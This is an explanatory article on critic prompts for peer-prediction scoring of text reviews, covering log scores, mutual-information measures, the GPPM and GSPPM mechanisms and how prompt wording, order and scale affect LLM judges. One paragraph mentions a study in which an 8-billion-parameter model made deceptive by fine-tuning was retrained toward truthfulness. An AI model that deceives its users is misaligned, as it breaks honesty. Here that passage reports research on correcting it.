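# Designing critic prompts for eliciting informative text evaluations from large language models

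## What is a critic prompt, and why does peer prediction need one?

A critic prompt instructs a language model to assess a text or a pair of texts. The text may be a review of a paper, a summary of a document or an answer to a question, written by a person or another model. Critic prompts are used in peer prediction, a line of work in economics and computer science on how to reward people for reporting honestly when nobody can check their reports. The basic idea is to score one person's report by how well it predicts another person's report on the same item.

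Academic reviewing shows why anyone would want this. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares a human review and a GPT-4 review of the same paper, submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. The submission was about initializing neural networks to learn symmetric functions, whose value does not depend on the order of their inputs. The human reviewer leaned towards rejection, arguing that researchers already knew how to learn symmetric functions and citing a numbered exercise in a textbook. The reviewer also found it hard to see how the idea would carry over to problems where prior knowledge is less precise. GPT-4 praised the theoretical contribution as valuable, called the focus on a single hidden layer both a strength and a weakness, and recommended more complex architectures and broader experiments.

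The second review would fit many papers with small changes. An editor would rather pay for the first, but has no correct review to compare them with, and length, grammar and topic no longer reveal which is weaker. Hiring a grader does not help much, because the grader also needs a reason to be careful and honest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed comparing reviewers' reports with one another instead, and named the method peer prediction.

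### Scoring a report by what it predicts

The scheme has a "center", meaning whoever collects the reports and pays for them. Each rater examines the item, forms a private impression and reports it. For each rater the center picks a second rater of the same item. It takes the first rater's report at face value, works out from it how likely each possible report by the second rater is, and then looks at what the second rater actually sent. The more probability the forecast gave to that actual report, the more the first rater earns. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a report x earns

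score(x, y) = log P(y | x)

when the peer report turns out to be y, where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

This rule is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their highest expected score only by forecasting what they believe. The rater doesn't have to write a forecast because the center derives one from the rater's report, and this matches the rater's own forecast only if the report is honest. So a rater who expects the peer to be honest does best by being honest too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the game, but there may be others, which raters might find by colluding.

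For example, suppose two reviewers each call a paper good or bad. Both say good with probability 0.4, both say bad with probability 0.4, and each of the two possible disagreements has probability 0.1. Each reviewer therefore says good half the time.

| First report | Peer report | Joint probability | Product of the marginals | Probability of the peer report given the first | Log score | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
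| good | good | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.470 |
| good | bad | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.916 |
| bad | good | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.916 |
| bad | bad | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.470 |

When a reviewer who liked the paper reports "good", the center forecasts a good peer report with probability 0.8. The reviewer's expected score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.500, and an honest "bad" has the same expected score. An uninformative report, such as an empty page, leaves the center with the base rate of one half and scores log 0.5 = −0.693. A reviewer who writes "good" without reading the paper has a lower expected score, −0.916, because the center forecasts 0.8 when the probability is still one half. A reviewer who liked the paper but reports "bad" has an expected score of −1.332.

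The center could also have got honest reports in that example by paying for simple agreement, because the case is symmetric, but this usually doesn't work. Miller and colleagues give an asymmetric example in the 2004 manuscript of their paper. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product pleases 85 percent of its users and a low-quality one pleases 45 percent. A user who had a bad experience should still believe that the next user will be pleased with probability 0.54. If paid for agreement, this user would claim to have been pleased. Under the log score, the honest complaint earns −0.69 in expectation and the false praise earns −0.75. Honesty earns only slightly more, but the center can multiply all payments by a constant to make the difference large enough to matter. For text, this means that a reviewer should not earn money by repeating what most reviewers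 would say anyway.

### The quantity behind the score

Some peer reports are easy to predict whatever the first report says. Subtracting that baseline gives pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more probable one text becomes once the other is known:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) illustrates PMI with a word-association experiment. People who see the word "shove" answer "push" 94 percent of the time, while "push" makes up only 0.05 percent of answers overall, so the pair has a PMI of 7.54 nats. In the reviewing example, a pair of matching verdicts has a PMI of 0.470 and a mismatched pair has −0.916. The term subtracted in PMI depends only on the peer report, which the first author doesn't control, so removing it doesn't change the incentives.

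Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this difference to score answers that language models give to the same question. They also used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness even when the model computing the probabilities had only 0.135 billion parameters, so the scoring model need not be able to answer the question itself.

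Averaging PMI over all pairs, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives Shannon mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of possible reports. For the two reviewers it comes to 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats, which is also the gap between the honest score of −0.500 and the uninformed score of −0.693. The equality also holds for other numbers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that the log scoring rule gives an unbiased estimate of Shannon mutual information. That result let them treat the scheme of Miller and colleagues as one case of a more general method, which pays each person for the mutual information between their report and a peer's.

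Their recipe allows other measures of shared information. The one that recurs in work on critic prompts is TVD-MI, mutual information measured by total variation distance. It compares the joint distribution, which describes two reports on the same item, with the product of the marginals, which describes two reports on unrelated items. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, write it as

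TVD-MI(X; Y) = ½ Σ | P(x, y) − P(x) P(y) |

Each of the four cells in the table differs from 0.25 by 0.15, so the differences sum to 0.6 and TVD-MI is half that, 0.3. TVD-MI also measures how well a yes-or-no rule that looks at two reports can tell matched pairs (two reports on the same item) from mismatched pairs (reports on different items). *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that TVD-MI equals the largest difference any such rule can achieve between its share of yes answers on matched pairs and its share on mismatched pairs. For the two reviewers, the best rule is to answer yes when the verdicts agree, which happens on 80 percent of matched pairs and 50 percent of mismatched pairs, a difference of 0.3.

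Both measures obey the data processing inequality, which is the reason for wanting to pay by them at all. Suppose an author turns a report X into another report X′ by any procedure, random or not, that involves no new access to the item or to the peer report. Then

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

and the same holds for TVD-MI. Padding, rewording and deleting can preserve the information shared with a peer report or destroy some of it, but they cannot add any. If the first reviewer reverses the verdict at random one time in five, agreement with the peer falls from 0.8 to 0.68, Shannon mutual information from 0.193 to 0.066 nats and TVD-MI from 0.3 to 0.18.

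*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses this inequality as its definition of resistance to gaming. The definition has two gaps. First, a reviewer who reverses every verdict loses nothing, because "bad" then predicts the peer's "good" as reliably as "good" did before. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that in certain settings no truthful mechanism can pay honest reporting strictly more than such consistent relabeling unless it starts with knowledge of the distribution. The center in the 2005 scheme has that knowledge, so it could penalize the false "bad" above. Second, as Robertson and Koyejo point out, the inequality does not cover reviewers who add the same useless material to their reports, because they are no longer merely processing what they saw.

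### Where the distribution comes from

All these calculations used the table, which the center is not given in practice. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating it from past ratings. A site could sort products into nine types, from those that please 10 percent of raters to those that please 90 percent, and count how many past products fall into each. This works because a rating takes few values. Miller and colleagues recognized that richer reports are harder to handle, since a full account of a restaurant visit may take pages. A scoring rule could elicit such an account in principle, but they thought this was often impractical and turned to coarse reports such as one to five stars.

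Researchers have found two ways to manage without knowing the distribution in advance. One is multi-task peer prediction, in which each rater judges many similar items and the center learns from the reports how they are correlated. A simple version gives a rater a point when two raters agree on the same item and takes a point away when the rater's report on one item agrees with the peer's report on a different one. In the running example, the average score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is again the TVD-MI. Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the approach from two possible reports to any finite list. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that their correlated agreement mechanism requires only the correlation structure, meaning whether each pair of possible reports occurs together more or less often than chance.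 When the center does not know even this, it can start from the observed frequency of every pair of reports on each task, as the mechanism in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) does.

The other way is to ask, as Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum does. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as the first mechanism for a single question that needs no such prior knowledge. The mechanism asks each person for an answer and a forecast of how others will answer, such as "70 percent of my peers will say good".

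Neither way works for free text. Star ratings from one to five allow 25 pairs, so a few hundred items are enough to estimate how often each pair occurs. Lu and colleagues worked with 911 reviews of 300 ICLR papers, but two reviewers practically never write the same review, so a pair of reviews occurs only once and its frequency is useless to the center. Forecasts don't work either, because a reviewer would have to assign a probability to every review a colleague might write. The center could ask for a rating and ignore the prose, but an editor often relies more on the arguments than on the number.

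A language model can roughly supply the missing probabilities. It is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in a text yields a probability for the whole text. Lu and colleagues therefore returned to the 2005 scheme and replaced its table with a model. They put the first review in a prompt, tell the model that it is the second reviewer of the same paper, and compute the log probability it gives to the review the second reviewer actually wrote. That log probability is the first reviewer's score in their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), which requires neither a history of similar items nor a forecast from anybody.

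The center gives up certainty about the distribution. Lu and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that some prompts keep the model's predictions within a small error ε of the true distribution of peer reports, which they describe as a strong assumption. They measure this error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log score lost by forecasting with the wrong distribution. Under this assumption, a careful and honest review beats an empty one by at least I(X; Y) − ε in expectation. For the good-or-bad reviewers, that lower bound is 0.193 − ε, so an ε of 0.2 would leave no guaranteed advantage.

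The prompt is therefore part of the mechanism, as the table was. Given a review and no instruction, a model could reasonably continue with another paragraph by the same reviewer or a reply from the paper's authors, so its probabilities would be for the wrong event. The prompt's sentence about a second reviewer makes those probabilities an estimate of P(y | x).

### Predicting, classifying and writing

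Many commercial models return text without the token probabilities needed to score a prediction. A designer can instead show the model both reports and ask for a label or a number. The label may indicate whether the two reports describe the same item, as in Robertson and Koyejo's version, and the number may be a probability or a grade for how strongly one report supports a claim in the other. The answer replaces part of the formulas above. A yes or no can be enough for TVD-MI, which depends only on whether a pair is more common among matched reports than among mismatched ones. Computing PMI also requires an estimate of how much more common the pair is.

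A prompt can also have the model read the item itself and write an evaluation. The output is a text rather than a score, and it may be as specific or as generic as the two ICLR reviews. A second prompt can then have a model score this evaluation against a peer report, as it would any other report.

Researchers use the word "critic" in two senses. In the statistics of mutual information, a critic is a function that takes a pair (x, y) and returns a number, typically higher for pairs that belong together. Researchers used to obtain one by training a neural network on many example pairs, separately for each task. Woodrow and Piech ask whether a language model can fill this role through prompts alone. The critic is then the function that the model and its prompt compute together, so rewording the prompt produces, strictly speaking, a different critic. Elsewhere in AI research, a critic is a model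 that writes critiques, such as comments on the errors in another model's answer, so it produces reports rather than scoring them.

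## Why does the wording change how much information the score captures?

The data processing inequality applies to the true mutual information between two reports, which nobody can observe for free text. An editor who uses a critic pays for reports based on one model's answers to one prompt. Those answers can capture less than the true mutual information, and changing the prompt can narrow or widen the gap.

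### What a yes-or-no question can capture

Suppose the model reads a pair of reports and answers yes or no, and let A be the set of pairs to which it answers yes. The critic's score is its rate of yes answers on matched pairs minus its rate on mismatched pairs:

score = Σ [ P(x, y) − P(x) P(y) ], summed over the pairs in A

The term in brackets is positive for pairs that occur more often among matched reports than among mismatched ones, and negative for pairs that occur less often. The terms sum to zero over all possible pairs because each of the two distributions sums to one, so the positive terms and the negative terms have totals of equal size. TVD-MI is half the sum of the terms' absolute values, so it equals the sum of the positive terms.

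No set A can give a higher score than that. The best critic answers yes to every pair with a positive term and no to every pair with a negative one. Any other critic leaves out a positive term or includes a negative one, which lowers its score. Answering partly at random doesn't help, because the expected score is then an average over several choices of A. Robertson and Koyejo write the same difference as the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one, which is Youden's J.

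Here are three questions that a designer might put to the model about the two reviewers who each call a paper good or bad.

| Question | Yes on matched pairs | Yes on mismatched pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the reports reach the same verdict? | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Do both reports praise the item? | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Are both texts reviews? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score captures all the available information when the prompt asks about the verdict, but only half when it asks about praise, even if the model never makes a mistake. The answer to the praise question is no whenever at least one report is negative, so an honest "bad" always scores zero, the same as a blank report. Reviewers who disliked the paper therefore have no reason to read it carefully. The answer to the last question is always yes, so no reviewer earns a reward from it.

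### How much a manipulation can gain

Xu and colleagues show what such errors do to resistance against gaming. Let σ be any way of altering a report without new access to the item, taken from a class of alterations that includes leaving the report alone. Suppose the expected score S stays within ε of the true information for every σ in the class. Then

E[S(σ(X), Y)] ≤ I(σ(X); Y) + ε ≤ I(X; Y) + ε ≤ E[S(X, Y)] + 2ε

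The first step applies the assumption about ε to the altered report, and the last step applies it to the original. The middle step is the data processing inequality. So a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε, and one that destroys more than 2ε of true information is certain to lower it. For the two reviewers, reversing the verdict one time in five lowers TVD-MI by 0.12. This is certain to lower the expected score if ε is 0.05, where 2ε is 0.1, but might not if ε is 0.1, where 2ε is 0.2.

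The assumption is hard to meet because ε has to cover the worst alteration in the class. A prompt may work well on ordinary reviews, but people seeking a higher score will send other kinds of text, such as reviews padded with filler, rewritten in an extreme tone or full of odd formatting. The model may have been trained on little text like this, so good answers on ordinary reviews are weak evidence about its answers on altered ones. Xu and colleagues call the condition strong for this reason and rely on experiments to check robustness. A designer also can't look up ε, because that would require knowing the true information.

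Yes-or-no critics are somewhat better protected against manipulation. Their expected score can't exceed TVD-MI on any text, so the first ε in the chain drops out, and a manipulation can gain no more than the amount by which the critic undervalues the original reports. That gain can still make manipulation worthwhile. Suppose a model misreads the first reviewer's verdict one time in five because the reviewer writes in a roundabout way, which lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.18. If the reviewer has another model rewrite the review so plainly that the critic always reads it correctly, the score rises by 0.12 although the review contains nothing new. Xu and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in one of their tests, where reorganizing ICLR reviews slightly raised a score based on token probabilities.

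### Noise, lost information and the wrong target

Wording can do harm in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The wording can add noise to the critic's answers. If a critic that compares verdicts gives the wrong answer at random on one pair in ten, its yes rate on matched pairs drops from 0.8 to 0.74 while its yes rate on mismatched pairs stays at 0.5, so the score falls from 0.3 to 0.24. Asking the critic several times, or in several wordings, and taking the majority answer would recover most of this loss, provided the errors are independent.

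A prompt can also lose information, as the question about praise does. Repeating that question doesn't help because the model answers it correctly every time, so the designer has to ask a different one.

Finally, wording can change what the critic measures. Two reviews of a paper on symmetric functions will both mention symmetric functions, so a model asked whether the reviews resemble each other could separate matched from mismatched pairs almost perfectly by topic and reach a score close to 1. This doesn't contradict the upper limit, since the reviews do share information about the topic. But someone who has read only the abstract could also name the topic, so a large gap between matched and mismatched pairs doesn't prove that a prompt picks up the reviewers' judgment. A critic that responds mainly to style will barely tell the two kinds of pair apart, because reviewers of the same paper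 need not write alike.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and swapped synonyms as trivial edits that should not affect a reliable model's scores. It treats a prompt with reordered criteria or a new framing as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check.

Most of the direct evidence on wording comes from LLM judges, which rate a text or choose the better of two. Like critics, they turn an instruction and a text into a label, so the same kinds of error can arise in critics. The errors may well differ in size when the question is about shared information.

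### Does a longer instruction help?

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested whether a detailed prompt determines what the model measures by adding instructions in steps. The study used seven models and eight datasets in which people had rated summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems on 34 criteria. The shortest prompt asked for the quality of the response on a scale from 1 to 5. The next added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The longest also defined the criterion and described what each score meant. For comparison, the study computed perplexity, which requires no prompt about quality and measures how unlikely a text is under the model given only the task.

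The table gives correlations with the human ratings, averaged over all criteria. Murugadoss and colleagues don't report perplexity for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
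| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved when the prompt named the criterion, but adding a rubric brought almost no further gain. Phi-3 did worse with the rubric than with the name alone. Rubrics helped more when the criterion was unusual or the task was harder. On a set of stories rated for qualities such as logicality, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the name and 0.340 with the rubric. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow long instructions better.

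The perplexity results are more worrying for anyone who asks a model about quality. Perplexity correlated with human ratings better than prompting did on criteria concerning a text's presentation (0.51 against 0.44), and the gap was larger for readability (0.731 against 0.341 for the best prompt). Murugadoss and colleagues raise the possibility that judges rate text higher partly because it resembles their training data, whatever the instruction says. The correlations can't settle this, because perplexity and prompted scores could track human ratings for different reasons. Perplexity was also nearly useless for some criteria. Its correlation was at most 0.108 for whether a conversational reply used the given facts, against 0.365 for GPT-4 Turbo when the prompt named the criterion.

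For critic prompts, this suggests working on naming the right thing to compare before writing a long definition of it. A definition is more likely to help when the designer wants something the model would not look for by default.

### The same question in other words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much rephrasing the same question changes judges' answers, using 25 judges and 880 items. In one pair of prompts, the first version begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second begins "Is the following statement accurate?" To account for ordinary noise, each judge evaluated every item twice in each wording. The study then compared how often a judge agreed with itself across wordings with how often it agreed with itself when the prompt stayed the same.

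Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 for ratings of a summary's coherence, 0.057 for factual correctness, 0.045 for choosing the better of two responses and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by vendor. With this grouping, only the effects on coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded 0.02, the researchers' threshold for practical importance.

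Individual judges show why the subtraction is necessary. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time it saw the same prompt, but only 66.8 percent of its ratings stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. Running one prompt twice would not reveal this sensitivity. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its own rating on just 67.0 percent of items with an unchanged prompt, and rewording lowered this to 61.6 percent, so its inconsistency is mostly noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude from their averages any judge that repeats its own ratings less than 90 percent of the time on a task.

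In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with five wordings of each prompt, five models and twelve datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all answers match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when they repeated the same prompt. Across wordings, their headline figure is 0.24, although their breakdown by task and model averages 0.40. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. One judge prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and another version asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement across the versions of that prompt averaged 0.31.

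The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and Bellibatlu and colleagues' main figures do not. This correction matters most for yes-or-no prompts. In Subasic and colleagues' data, yes-or-no judges gave identical answers across wordings more often than judges with longer scales, but their agreement beyond chance was lower. If a critic nearly always answers yes, it will look stable under any rewording even though its answers carry almost no information.

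Much of the error caused by wording disappears in averages. Subasic and colleagues found that the best wording beat the default by at most 0.02 in correlation with human ratings, even though the wordings disagreed on many individual items. When they averaged the scores from all five wordings, the correlations on three datasets rose from 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. This is consistent with wording acting largely as noise, though they note that repeated judging alone might explain part of the gain. Wording can still affect results after averaging. When judges rated the correctness of answers from four models, changing the wording altered the models' ranking in 43.3 percent of comparisons, though it never did so in one dialogue test.

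In peer prediction, each report earns its own payment, so disagreement on single items matters more than it does in a benchmark average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each compared the answers to each of ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts, and the preferred answer changed between prompts for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. A reviewer whose payment depended on one of those five comparisons would gain or lose money because of the editor's arbitrary choice of wording.

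Some researchers doubt that models are as sensitive to prompt wording as such studies imply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, such as marking a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected format. Scores varied less between prompts when an LLM judge checked the meaning of the answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this concerns the model being tested and leaves open how stable the judge is. Their judges chose from small fixed sets of labels, so mismatched formats can't explain much of what they found.

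### Order and answer scale

When a critic compares two texts, their order can also affect its judgment. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found that judges making comparisons favored one position, and that the favored position differed from judge to judge. A fixed correction would therefore help with some models and hurt with others. Showing each pair in both orders is safer. Bellibatlu and colleagues learned this from an earlier version of their benchmark, which they withdrew because it always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfectly stable and accurate. Robertson and Koyejo likewise average the two directions when they score single pairs of reports.

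The answer scale also matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen numerical scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2 percent of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0-to-5 scale. For a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the share was 24.0 percent. Scores were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that required judgment, such as rating an essay (19.9 percent), than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8 percent).

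Small changes to the scale's endpoints had large effects. On a scale from 6 to 7, 16.0 percent of scores moved by more than 10 points, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5 percent did. Rounding may explain some of this. A judge that gives 7 as its top mark on the second scale loses 20 points in the conversion, even if its assessment of the text is the same. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found the closest agreement with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on one from 0 to 10.

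A finer scale also conveys less information than its number of levels suggests. Gondara and colleagues scored 15,406 responses with three judges and found that a scale from 0 to 100 conveyed only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels would. A yes-or-no verdict left several responses tied for first place in 77 to 78 percent of prompts. Such ties are a serious problem for anyone who wants to pick the single best response, although the models that Gondara and colleagues trained on the selected responses showed no detectable difference between formats. Ties are harmless in themselves for a critic that estimates TVD-MI, because the best possible critic gives only two answers, but estimating PMI requires a finer scale.

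## How can a prompt make the model predict a reviewer's content and not the style?

A model that predicts a second review from a first assigns a probability to every token, including many that reveal little about what the reviewer thought. A reviewer can therefore gain by sharing a peer's vocabulary or tone. Lu and colleagues tried to address this problem in their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) by having a model rewrite all reviews in one format. They also put the reviewed paper's abstract in the prompt.

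### From two reviews to a score

GPPM casts the model as the second reviewer and asks for its own judgments of the paper, but the model never gets to write them. The center inserts the actual second review as the answer and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

GPPM(x, y) = Σ log P(yₖ | prompt containing x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Here yₖ is the k-th token of the second review. To score the second reviewer, the center swaps the two reviews.

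Suppose the second review includes the sentence "The baselines are weak". Without the first review, the model might give "baselines" a probability of 0.02 and "weak" a probability of 0.1. If the first reviewer complains about missing comparisons, these could rise to 0.08 and 0.3. The first reviewer then gains log 4 + log 3, or about 2.5 nats, without using either word.

### What the guarantee assumes

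Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of effort. A careful reviewer forms a detailed impression X of the paper. A reviewer who skims it forms only part of that impression, L, such as whether the writing is good, and one who makes no effort learns nothing. The peer, whose review is Y, is careful and honest.

The guarantee assumes that some prompts keep the model within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the truth after every careful, honest review, and that the reviewers know this. A careful, honest review then leads in expected score by at least the following amount.

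| Alternative | Guaranteed lead of a careful, honest review |
|---|---|
| Careful but dishonest | −ε |
| Skimmed, honest or not | I(X; Y given L) − ε |
| No effort | I(X; Y) − ε |

I(X; Y given L) is the information that the two careful reviews share beyond what skimming reveals. The first row means that a reviewer could still gain from dishonesty, but by no more than ε.

The proof has two steps. First, careful and honest reviewers score at most ε less than they would with a perfect forecast, by the definition of the divergence. Second, all other reviewers score at most what a perfect forecast based on their own knowledge would earn, because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. This second bound holds however badly the model predicts, so the proof requires accurate predictions only after careful, honest reviews. The error therefore counts only once here, while the general argument about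 manipulation allows a gain of 2ε.

The center multiplies scores by a rate to turn them into payments. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer $100 in time and a skimmed one $20, and that careful reviews share 5 nats, 3 of which skimming would also reveal. Skimming then saves $80 and loses 2 nats, so with a perfect model, a rate of $40 per nat would offset the savings. If ε is 0.5, a reviewer might still gain up to $20 at that rate by skimming or lying. Raising the rate to $80 per nat makes skimming unprofitable, but it also raises the possible gain from lying to $40, because the rate multiplies the model's error too.

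The assumption is only that good prompts exist, so a designer still has to find one. The designer can't measure ε but can rank prompts by their average score over many pairs of careful, honest reviews. This average equals a constant minus the model's average error, and the constant depends only on the reviews, so a prompt that scores higher on the same pairs has a smaller average error. But that error could still be large, and the prompt may only be better at predicting style.

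The error also adds up over a text. If the model loses an average of 0.01 nats per token, it loses 3 nats over a 300-token review, which is more than the 2 nats that separate careful reading from skimming in the example. Lu and colleagues say that prompt engineering is one factor in prediction quality and that they wrote their own prompts "without extensive refinement".

### Two kinds of shortcut

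Language models tend to continue in the style they are shown. If the first review is terse, a model will assign a higher probability to a terse second review. If this makes each of 300 tokens in the second review 1 percent more probable, the score rises by 3 nats, which is more than the reviewer gained above for anticipating the complaint about weak baselines.

Lu and colleagues call such effects "shortcuts", a machine learning term for irrelevant features that a system relies on. For example, an image classifier might recognize cows by the grass around them. The paper uses the term for two things that need different treatment.

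If reviewers of the same paper are no more alike in style than reviewers of different papers, a match in style doesn't help predict the peer's review. A model that rewards such a match is making a prediction error, and a better model would reward it less.

The other is content that reviews share but that takes little effort to write. Many reviews begin by summarizing the paper, and two summaries of the same paper do predict each other. Even with a perfect model, the score would reward a reviewer for including a summary, because the information is part of the true I(X; Y). The center can stop rewarding summaries only by changing what it measures.

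### Rewriting the reviews first

The first remedy is preprocessing, in which a model rewrites both reviews before another model scores them. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 for academic reviews and GPT-3.5 for restaurant reviews, which are shorter and simpler. The prompt for academic reviews asks for one line per evaluation, each beginning with "The reviewer" followed by "appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". If a reviewer praises the writing and the experiments in one sentence, the model must split it into two lines. The lines should be concise and leave out details of the paper's content, "such as topics, ideas, methods, findings, and any mathematical symbols".

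The second reviewer's prompt specifies the same format for judgments, so the model can predict the standard openings whatever the first review contains. More of the variation in the score should then come from what the reviewers liked or disliked.

In an example from Lu and colleagues, this turns one review of the paper on symmetric functions into seven lines, one of which criticizes the paper for addressing a problem that is already well understood. Such a line leaves out supporting details like the textbook exercise cited in the human review of this paper. The prompt also excludes mathematical symbols, but one line still refers to a step in the proof of Lemma 4 and to the parameter R. This lapse probably helped, because only a careful reader would raise a doubt about a particular step.

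By the data processing inequality, rewriting two reviews can't add to the information they share, and it may well remove some. Preprocessing therefore helps only if it reduces the model's error by more than the information lost. The ban on details also removes some of the shared summary, so it helps prevent both kinds of shortcut. How much detail to keep depends on the task, and Lu and colleagues advise tailoring the preprocessing prompt to it.

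### Putting the abstract in the prompt

The second remedy is the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM). It adds a synopsis θ, meaning cheap public information about the item, to what the model sees:

GSPPM(x, y, θ) = log P(y | x, θ)

The two mechanisms use the same prompt, which has a slot for the abstract. GPPM fills this slot with "Not Provided". When the slot contains the abstract, the model already assigns a high probability to the second reviewer mentioning the paper's topic and main claims, so a first review that repeats them barely changes the prediction and scores close to zero.

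The guarantees keep their form, but every information term now measures only what the reviews share beyond the synopsis. Lu and colleagues work out the consequences for a simple case in which skimming reveals exactly what the synopsis contains. In the running example, the abstract would then account for the 3 nats available to a skimmer.

| Mechanism | Guaranteed lead over a skimmed review | Guaranteed lead over no effort |
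|---|---|---|
| GPPM | 2 − ε | 5 − ε |
| GSPPM | 2 − ε | 2 − ε |

If prediction errors are equal, adding the abstract to the prompt doesn't change the guaranteed gap in reward between careful reviewers and skimmers, but it shrinks the one between careful reviewers and those who do nothing. Skimmers therefore lose the partial reward they could earn under GPPM. These are lower bounds, so the actual gaps may be larger.

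In practice GSPPM should also have less noise, because the score no longer varies with how well a reviewer restates the abstract. But the payment for 2 nats must now cover the whole $100 cost of a careful review, so the rate rises from $40 to $50 per nat and any prediction error becomes proportionally more expensive.

### The original experiments

Lu and colleagues tested the mechanisms on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020 and of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. They chose 2020 because few reviewers would have used a language model then. They computed the token probabilities with Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For models whose token probabilities aren't available, they also tried a "judgment" version, in which GPT-4 rates how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each statement in the second.

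They drew 500 pairs of ICLR reviews and 1,000 pairs of Yelp reviews, then damaged the first review of each pair by replacing it with a review of another item, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other judgment from the rewritten list. The table shows the average drop in score. The number in brackets is the drop divided by its standard deviation across pairs, which makes the two versions comparable.

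| Damage to the first review | ICLR, token version | ICLR, judgment version | Yelp, token version | Yelp, judgment version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of another item | 20.8 (1.01), p = 5.0 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 4.5 (0.51), p = 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5.0 (0.46), p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.1 (0.19), p = 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Half the sentences deleted | 5.1 (0.34), p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 (0.31), p = 9.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.5 (0.07), p = 0.016 | 0.1 (0.05), p = 0.068 |
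| Half the judgments deleted | 8.9 (0.84), p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2.2 (0.42), p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.4 (0.07), p = 0.012 | 0.4 (0.14), p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

All the average scores fell, and all but one of the drops were statistically significant (p < 0.05). For comparison, Lu and colleagues also applied the log score to the reviewers' numerical ratings alone. Replacing a review with one of another item then produced standardized drops of only 0.34 on ICLR and 0.09 on Yelp, so the text contained information that the ratings lacked.

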